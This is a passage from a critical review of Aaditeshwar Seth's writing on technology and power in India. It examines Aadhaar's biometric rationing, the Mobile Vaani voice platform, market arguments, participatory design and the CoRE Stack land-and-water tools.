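The central government is also removing ration cards on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that holders have three months to reactivate them through e-KYC, an electronic identity check. Kerala asked in October for more time to complete e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026). A card may be inactive because a household has moved away, or because a scanner kept rejecting its members. Jharkhand cancelled cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" beneficiaries, but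 a survey reported by The Wire found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the social justice ministry had issued rules on alternative documents for people who have no Aadhaar number or whose biometric check fails. These rules resemble the offline fallback that Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend after more than a decade of research on such systems, but the ministry doesn't run the ration shops.

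### Facebook and the market's version of the problem

Facebook is Seth's main example of market-led technology. He argues that the company pursued user engagement, which rewards sensational posts, and acted slowly when people used the platform to spread false news. He also criticizes the company's remedy, a single set of standards that central reviewers and algorithms apply to very different societies. Seth wants communities of users to make and enforce their own rules instead, and he prefers Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate forums.

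Facebook's owner, now called Meta, has since given users more say over individual posts. An independent Oversight Board began hearing appeals against content decisions in 2020, and in 2025 Meta started replacing professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes that users write and rate. Meta still controls how posts spread. Seth has also spoken positively about the platforms, telling Kannaiah that communities were using WhatsApp and Facebook effectively to organize unions and social movements.

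### How the same forces enter organizations

In his summary of the book, Seth says the pursuit of profit and social control also shapes how organizations work. Staff have separate roles, managers reward them for raising profits, and "moral buffers" make harm feel like someone else's responsibility. For example, an engineer who works on fingerprint-matching software may never meet anyone it rejects.

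Seth admits that something similar happened at Gram Vaani. When the team was small, moderators who noticed poor recordings told the field staff, who then coached the volunteers concerned. As Mobile Vaani grew, Gram Vaani divided its staff by function, and these informal exchanges declined. Field staff still sympathized with users whose calls dropped, but the engineers, and increasingly the moderators, lost touch with users. The engineers improved help features more slowly, and an automated call with recorded tips replaced the moderators' coaching calls. Gram Vaani eventually scheduled regular meetings between teams and gave user support higher priority.

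This account weakens Seth's emphasis on profit. Gram Vaani existed to help poor people and still drifted away from them, so growth and a shortage of money can cause such drift even without a profit motive. In 2025 Seth complained of newcomers to his field who would do anything to increase their user count, but Gram Vaani itself paid its volunteer clubs partly by the number of active users. It also paid extra for good recordings, which gave volunteers a reason to care about more than user numbers.

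Seth suspects that some large companies deliberately separate their engineering and business teams. Engineers hear that their work is changing the world, while business teams know more about the harm it does. Separate reporting lines make it harder for employees to share what they know or join a union. Hierarchy can also silence junior staff who notice problems. Seth cites news reports that a few Facebook employees set up their own task force on misinformation when the leadership's response was inadequate. He favors giving workers formal influence, including seats on company boards.

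Seth uses Uber as an example of a gap in outlook between the people who design a system and the workers it directs. Uber's app nudged drivers to keep driving, and drivers had to meet extremely demanding targets to earn bonuses. Their earnings shrank while Uber's office staff earned high salaries. Seth attributes this to political ideology, arguing that white-collar workers mind inequality less than blue-collar workers and are less inclined to join unions. The comparisons he cites date from 1989 or earlier, long before Uber existed. The profit motive explains the nudges at least as well, because managers could demand them even from engineers who sympathized with the drivers.

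### The case for markets

Seth cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* for the belief that laissez-faire competition gives everyone an equal opportunity. This isn't quite fair to Hayek, who rejected dogmatic laissez-faire in that book and accepted that competition leaves people with unequal incomes. Hayek's stronger argument is that no central authority can gather everything people know about their own circumstances, whereas prices help people act on that knowledge. Seth makes a similar complaint about Aadhaar's designers.

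A defender of markets could therefore accept much of Seth's first pattern and conclude that ration customers need a choice of shops. India has since introduced that choice through One Nation One Ration Card, which uses the Aadhaar identity system to let people collect rations away from their usual shop. Aadhaar can therefore make customers less dependent on a particular dealer, although it also makes them depend on a working scanner.

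Commercial competition has also made communication much cheaper. Sen and colleagues note that the Indian company Jio disrupted the telecoms market with very low-cost 4G. Mobile Vaani relied on the rapid spread of mobile phones, and Seth wrote that by 2018 internet access had become good enough to reconsider letting volunteers moderate recordings. He acknowledges that market-driven growth has enabled communication "at unprecedented scale" and contributed to social development. His main criticism is that companies neglect what happens when people use their products.

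Seth's point that people start from unequal positions is a good answer to the claim that competition treats everyone equally. It is less helpful for the case of a poor family that values a cheap phone even if richer families gain more from theirs. The poor family is better off in absolute terms but may have less power relative to richer families, and Seth doesn't explain how to weigh that gain against that loss.

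## How technology can shift power to marginalized people

Seth thinks shifting power takes more than good design, because many problems start when people begin to use a system. Voice was a sensible choice for Mobile Vaani's users, but most of the men Gram Vaani met had never used a recorded menu, although they could make and answer calls, and many women had no phone of their own. Somebody had to visit and show people what the service was for. Seth calls the need for such work "not a novel insight", since organizations have always employed people to run their technology. He complains that researchers write a great deal about ethical design and very little about ethical operation, partly because they tend to study prototypes.

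### Three layers and one set of values

Seth divides a project into objectives, design and deployment management. The objectives should include a theory of change, an account of how the work will lead to the result. Design covers the user interface, the data and algorithms, and the wider arrangement of people and organizations around the technology, to which his maps of power apply. Deployment management covers the team's work after release, such as training users, watching for misuse and correcting faults.

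Seth argues that the same values should guide decisions in all three layers. He means values that the team itself holds, whereas in value sensitive design, designers build principles such as privacy into the product. A team that cares about inclusion might notice that volunteers are training only their friends, which a privacy setting can't detect.

Seth gives Mobile Vaani's recruitment of volunteers as an example of how a technology's use should feed back into its design. Volunteers identified most with people like themselves, so the team began to recruit from more groups in the hope of reaching a wider range of users. It then made this part of its standard model.

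Seth also uses the layers to check whether a project's conduct matches its stated aims.

| Layer | Mobile Vaani | Aadhaar |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Help people with little schooling share information and question officials | Remove duplicate claims and give undocumented people an accepted identity |
| Design | Voice menus, free calls, local clubs | Central fingerprint matching that people have to manage for themselves |
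| Deployment management | Listens to complaints and changes how it recruits and trains volunteers | Leaves social workers and officials to fix many errors informally |

Seth concludes that Aadhaar's aims express fairness and equality but its operation doesn't, and he doubts its designers' commitment to those values. However, he also says the government seems to take a utilitarian view, in which the overall benefit outweighs pockets of failure. If so, the project's operation is consistent with the government's values, and Seth disagrees with the values themselves. A government that openly wanted to watch its citizens could be just as consistent, so Seth needs power-based equality as a separate requirement.

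### Acting before it is too late

Seth uses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to explain why good intentions often come too late. When a technology is new, people can still change it but know little about the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, many others depend on the technology and changing it has become expensive. Those who prefer things as they are can then cite the cost as an argument against change.

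Seth answers that technologists know more than this suggests. Mobile Vaani and similar projects have shown that skilled users tend to take over a service, that women get left out and that some people need in-person training. A new project can plan for these problems with local chapters, complaint channels and regular checks on who is using the service.

This deals with familiar problems better than with the surprises that Seth says will always occur. Feedback can reveal a fault early, but it doesn't make the fault easy to fix. The government has added virtual ID numbers to Aadhaar, which make it harder for companies to combine their records on a person, and people have proposed offline checks for when the network fails. Seth thinks such changes reduce some of the harm but leave control centralized. Rebuilding a system with a billion registered people is harder than splitting a statewide service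 into district chapters, as Gram Vaani could do when it was coordinating dozens of volunteers.

### How much users should control

The economist E. F. Schumacher promoted "appropriate technology", meaning tools simple and cheap enough for their users to run and repair. In Scandinavia, researchers developed participatory design to give workers a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. They trained workers to take part and paid attention to conflicts between workers and managers. Seth takes from both traditions the principle that users should help design and manage a system. Once they understand how it works, they can steer it away from harm and handle local exceptions its designers did not foresee.

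Seth doubts that large platforms will follow the full Scandinavian method, because consultation and training take time and founders want to grow quickly so they can raise more money. He therefore puts more responsibility on the people who manage platforms. This is realistic, but it gives up part of what made participatory design attractive.

Mobile Vaani makes the same compromise. Seth says in his book summary that involving users "has always been a key principle for us", but in his 2020 paper he says that "most decisions were actually not taken in consultation with the users". Both statements can be true if they refer to different decisions. Volunteers in a farming district arranged for agricultural institutes to answer callers' questions, and those in a district with many young users arranged career advice. Gram Vaani decided how to organize the clubs, how to pay volunteers and who would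 moderate. By Seth's definition of power, users and volunteers gained much more influence over the service's content than over how it worked.

### How a complaint becomes pressure

Suppose a caller records a message saying that a government jobs program hasn't paid her. A moderator publishes the message, so her neighbors and local officials can hear it. A volunteer takes the complaint to the official responsible, and moderators remind the volunteer to follow it up and tell the caller what happened. The official may know the volunteer personally and may fear that the complaint will reach someone more senior.

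Seth gives two examples in the slides for his Oslo talk. In the first, callers reported that officials were demanding bribes to enroll people in Aadhaar. The block development officer, a local administrator, visited the site, and the officials then had to pay fines. In the second, a caller reported that malaria had killed three people in a week in a village that health agencies had ignored. An ambulance arrived with first aid and fumigation equipment.

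This is a working example of what Seth calls a regulatory loop, but in the bribery case it depended on an honest superior. If the block development officer had been taking a share of the bribes, publicity alone might have achieved little. The caller also relies on the volunteer's contacts, which she would lose if he quit.

Gram Vaani surveyed several hundred users through its automated phone system. Seth reports that 64% said they had become more able to deal with local government problems themselves, 84% said volunteers had helped them a great deal, and 88% said the service had reconnected them with their culture. The last result counts against the approach of the early volunteers from human rights groups, who had discouraged people from recording folk songs because they wanted to concentrate on governance.

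Seth mentions no comparison group, so the survey can't show what Mobile Vaani caused. Some of these people might have become more confident anyway, as phones spread and they gained experience with officials. People who had stopped using the service were probably less likely to answer, and some respondents may have wanted to please the organization that was helping them. A feeling of agency also doesn't show that officials treated anyone better. Seth also cites more than 300 success stories from users, which are good evidence that complaints sometimes worked, but measuring how often they worked would also require counting the complaints that failed.

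### Where Mobile Vaani fell short

The service never solved the problem of reaching women. Most volunteers were men, who found it hard to approach women in conservative villages. Gram Vaani started an all-women club, but its members couldn't travel freely and it attracted few users. Going through women's savings groups worked better because they met regularly and in private. But the poorest women, who might have gained most, were again the hardest to reach, because their groups met irregularly when members were working or had migrated for work.

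Volunteers also used their position to favor some people over others. Some trained a select group of users and neglected the rest, or spoke on behalf of less educated callers instead of helping them record their own messages. One club had a conflict after electing a lower-class volunteer as its coordinator. Gram Vaani learned of such problems partly because users could complain about the service on the service itself. It changed how it selected and trained volunteers, and Seth says these incidents became rare.

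Central moderation is harder to reconcile with his theory, because one group decides what everyone hears. Seth says the policy is liberal, and only about 0.5% of rejections are for objectionable content, which reflects well on the users. Most of the others are for poorly prepared recordings, so moderators probably reject people with little practice at speaking in public most often, and these are people Mobile Vaani particularly wanted to hear from.

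Money has been the most persistent difficulty. Seth (2019), in *The Elusive Model of Technology, Media, Social Development, and Financial Sustainability*, explains that Gram Vaani, a for-profit company, raised about $600,000 from investors and hoped to support itself through advertising. It soon found that local news attracted users quickly and cheaply, but this worked reliably only for fairly well-off young men living near towns. Women and poorer families cost more to reach and needed more complicated help. A chart in the Oslo slides shows that 17 of 20 volunteer clubs spent 35 rupees or less per user gained, while the other three spent more than 50.

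Gram Vaani failed to raise another round of investment and survived on grants. Donors wanted to reach the poor but mostly paid for work on health, gender rights and financial literacy. Seth says these programs "now occupy the bulk of our time and mindspace", leaving little attention for holding officials to account.

The government was similarly selective, financing some of Gram Vaani's health projects but declining to fund Mobile Vaani as a way to improve governance. It also failed to adopt two pilots that Seth considers successful. Under one, workers on the national jobs program were told by phone when the government had paid their wages and could dispute the amount. Officials formed a committee but acted on none of the recommendations. Under the other, experienced social workers could take on other people's stalled welfare complaints and supply the missing documents.

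Seth suspects that the state avoids projects that challenge existing power, though he acknowledges that the way Gram Vaani presented itself may have contributed. Slow procurement and changing electoral priorities could also be partly responsible. Whatever the reason, the power of a service that pressures officials is insecure if the service depends on those officials, or on donors with other priorities, to keep running.

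### When information gives people bargaining power

Seth points to a text-message pilot in the state of Uttar Pradesh as an alternative to Aadhaar. Villagers received a message whenever the government delivered grain, kerosene or other goods to their ration shop, so a shopkeeper who was selling the stock elsewhere could no longer claim that it hadn't arrived. The messages gave customers evidence to use against the shopkeeper instead of requiring them to prove their identity, as Aadhaar does.

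Seth says the pilot helped people resist this trick and made them more confident in claiming their rights, but he gives no figures. The messages couldn't stop a shopkeeper from cheating on weight or inventing customers, and a household that had to use one particular shop still needed someone to enforce its claim.

Research on market prices supports this caution. Seth cites two studies for his claim that price information has given farmers more bargaining power, but the studies reach different conclusions. Robert Jensen studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile phone coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. The fishermen began calling several markets before landing their catch. Price differences between markets shrank, waste almost disappeared, and fishermen's profits rose by about 8% while consumers paid about 4% less.

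Sandip Mitra and colleagues told potato farmers in randomly chosen villages of West Bengal what wholesale buyers were paying. Average farm prices didn't rise. The farmers couldn't sell directly in the wholesale market, so they still had to sell to local middlemen. The information did make farm prices follow wholesale prices more closely, which helped farmers when wholesale prices were high and hurt them when wholesale prices were low.

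The fishermen could take their catch elsewhere, but the potato farmers mostly could not do the same with their crop. Price information alone therefore gives people less power than Seth's sentence about farmers suggests. His broader argument is more convincing because he says people also need organizations and contacts that help them act on what they know.

### Why technologists might act

Seth bases his hope for change largely on what he calls Marx's humanism, the view that people want their work to be useful to others. He also likes Marx's point that even a poor architect, unlike a bee, imagines a building before putting it up. Seth wants technologists to imagine a different social system, rather than simply carry out the specifications they receive from the existing one.

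Seth's favorite precedent is the Lucas Plan of 1976. Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer, was considering layoffs when its workers drew up a plan to use the company's technology for socially useful products. They visited hospitals and old people's homes, studied possible markets and proposed products such as vehicles for disabled people and portable life-support equipment. They built some of these products, but the company rejected the plan, and the workers had no power to make it accept.

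This explains Seth's interest in giving workers formal authority. German law puts employee representatives on the boards of large companies, and he thinks they could speak up about how a company's technology affects people. He would also add social scientists to boards. But employees' interests can differ from users'. Engineers on Aadhaar's board would not necessarily speak for someone whose fingerprints fail to authenticate, so the proposals for user associations that Seth mentions are at least as important as employee representation.

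Seth also sees promise in the commons, meaning resources that a community owns and manages together. He takes open-source software as evidence that people will innovate without expecting to get rich. Platform cooperatives, in which workers or users own the service, could buy what they need from ordinary companies at first and become more self-sufficient as they grow. In his ICTworks post, Seth also suggests using intellectual property rights to restrict inventions to socially good purposes. Technologists couldn't follow both suggestions for the same tool, because the usual definition of open source doesn't allow such restrictions.

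*Overcoming Paradigms That Disempower* (Seth, 2022) ends with 17 questions for individual technologists about their own work. Tim Unwin suggests in the foreword that they might go on office walls. A list like this can help an engineer notice a problem, but she still needs enough authority to act on it.

One objection is that well-paid engineers have little reason to take the risk, since they benefit from their companies' growth and rarely meet the people it harms. Seth replies that technologists are workers too and will change their minds "sooner or later", but he gives no reason to expect it soon. The Lucas workers are a poor test because they were trying to save their own jobs as well as make useful things, whereas highly paid engineers may have to act against their own interests.

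Seth points out that a small number of people run platforms with millions or billions of users, so a determined minority of them could make a difference. This is more plausible than all of them deciding to act, provided that companies can't simply replace those who do.

It is unclear how many technologists Seth's call has reached. Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The front matter includes four endorsements, but these are there to recommend the book, and Seth thanks one of the endorsers, Andy Dearden, in the acknowledgements for helping to strengthen the argument. In *Using AI to Banish the Echo Chamber*, Seth (2026) recalls that the "few readers of the book" were puzzled by the chapter on public debate, though he still thinks its subject is vital.

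### The CoRE Stack and AI

Seth's main current project is the CoRE Stack, a set of public datasets and software tools that help rural communities manage land and water. It combines satellite data with machine learning to map things like land use and water availability. Seth explained to Kannaiah in 2025 that villagers can use the maps to find a good site for a farm pond or a check dam (a small barrier that slows a stream). They compare the suggested site with what they know about the place, then ask for public money to build the pond or dam.

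This is a fairly direct attempt to shift power. Seth said that officials often planned such works from above and that local power relations affected where they were built. A family with a good map has a better argument for a pond near its own fields. But the panchayat (the elected village council) still has to approve the plan. If the same powerful families dominate the council, the map may only make their decision easier to criticize.

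The CoRE Stack team describes its approach as "More participation, less AI". It reported in 2026 that villagers can contest and correct the system's outputs, and that staff rarely mention AI when they explain the app. The team also says its field visits confirm that this approach improves people's understanding of their landscape and draws attention to caste inequalities in access to resources. These reports are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the tool. IIT Delhi's *Congratulations to CoRE Stack* reports that the project was among the top 20 of more than 1,350 entries in a 2026 competition, but the judges' approval doesn't show that villagers gained power.

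In the 2025 interview, Seth was optimistic about using AI to translate messages and make services such as Gram Vaani's easier to use. He warned that AI is less predictable than an ordinary phone and can spread misinformation, so users need to question its output. This advice is sensible but demanding for users who may have little schooling, and it moves some of the responsibility from technologists to users.

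By April 2026, Seth had become interested in AI summaries as a remedy for echo chambers. He wants the messages people receive to be relevant to their situation, credible and complete, and thinks AI could make them more complete by including views that a reader would otherwise miss. Someone still has to decide which views to include. If a company makes that decision centrally, users will need a way to challenge it, as they do with a human moderator.
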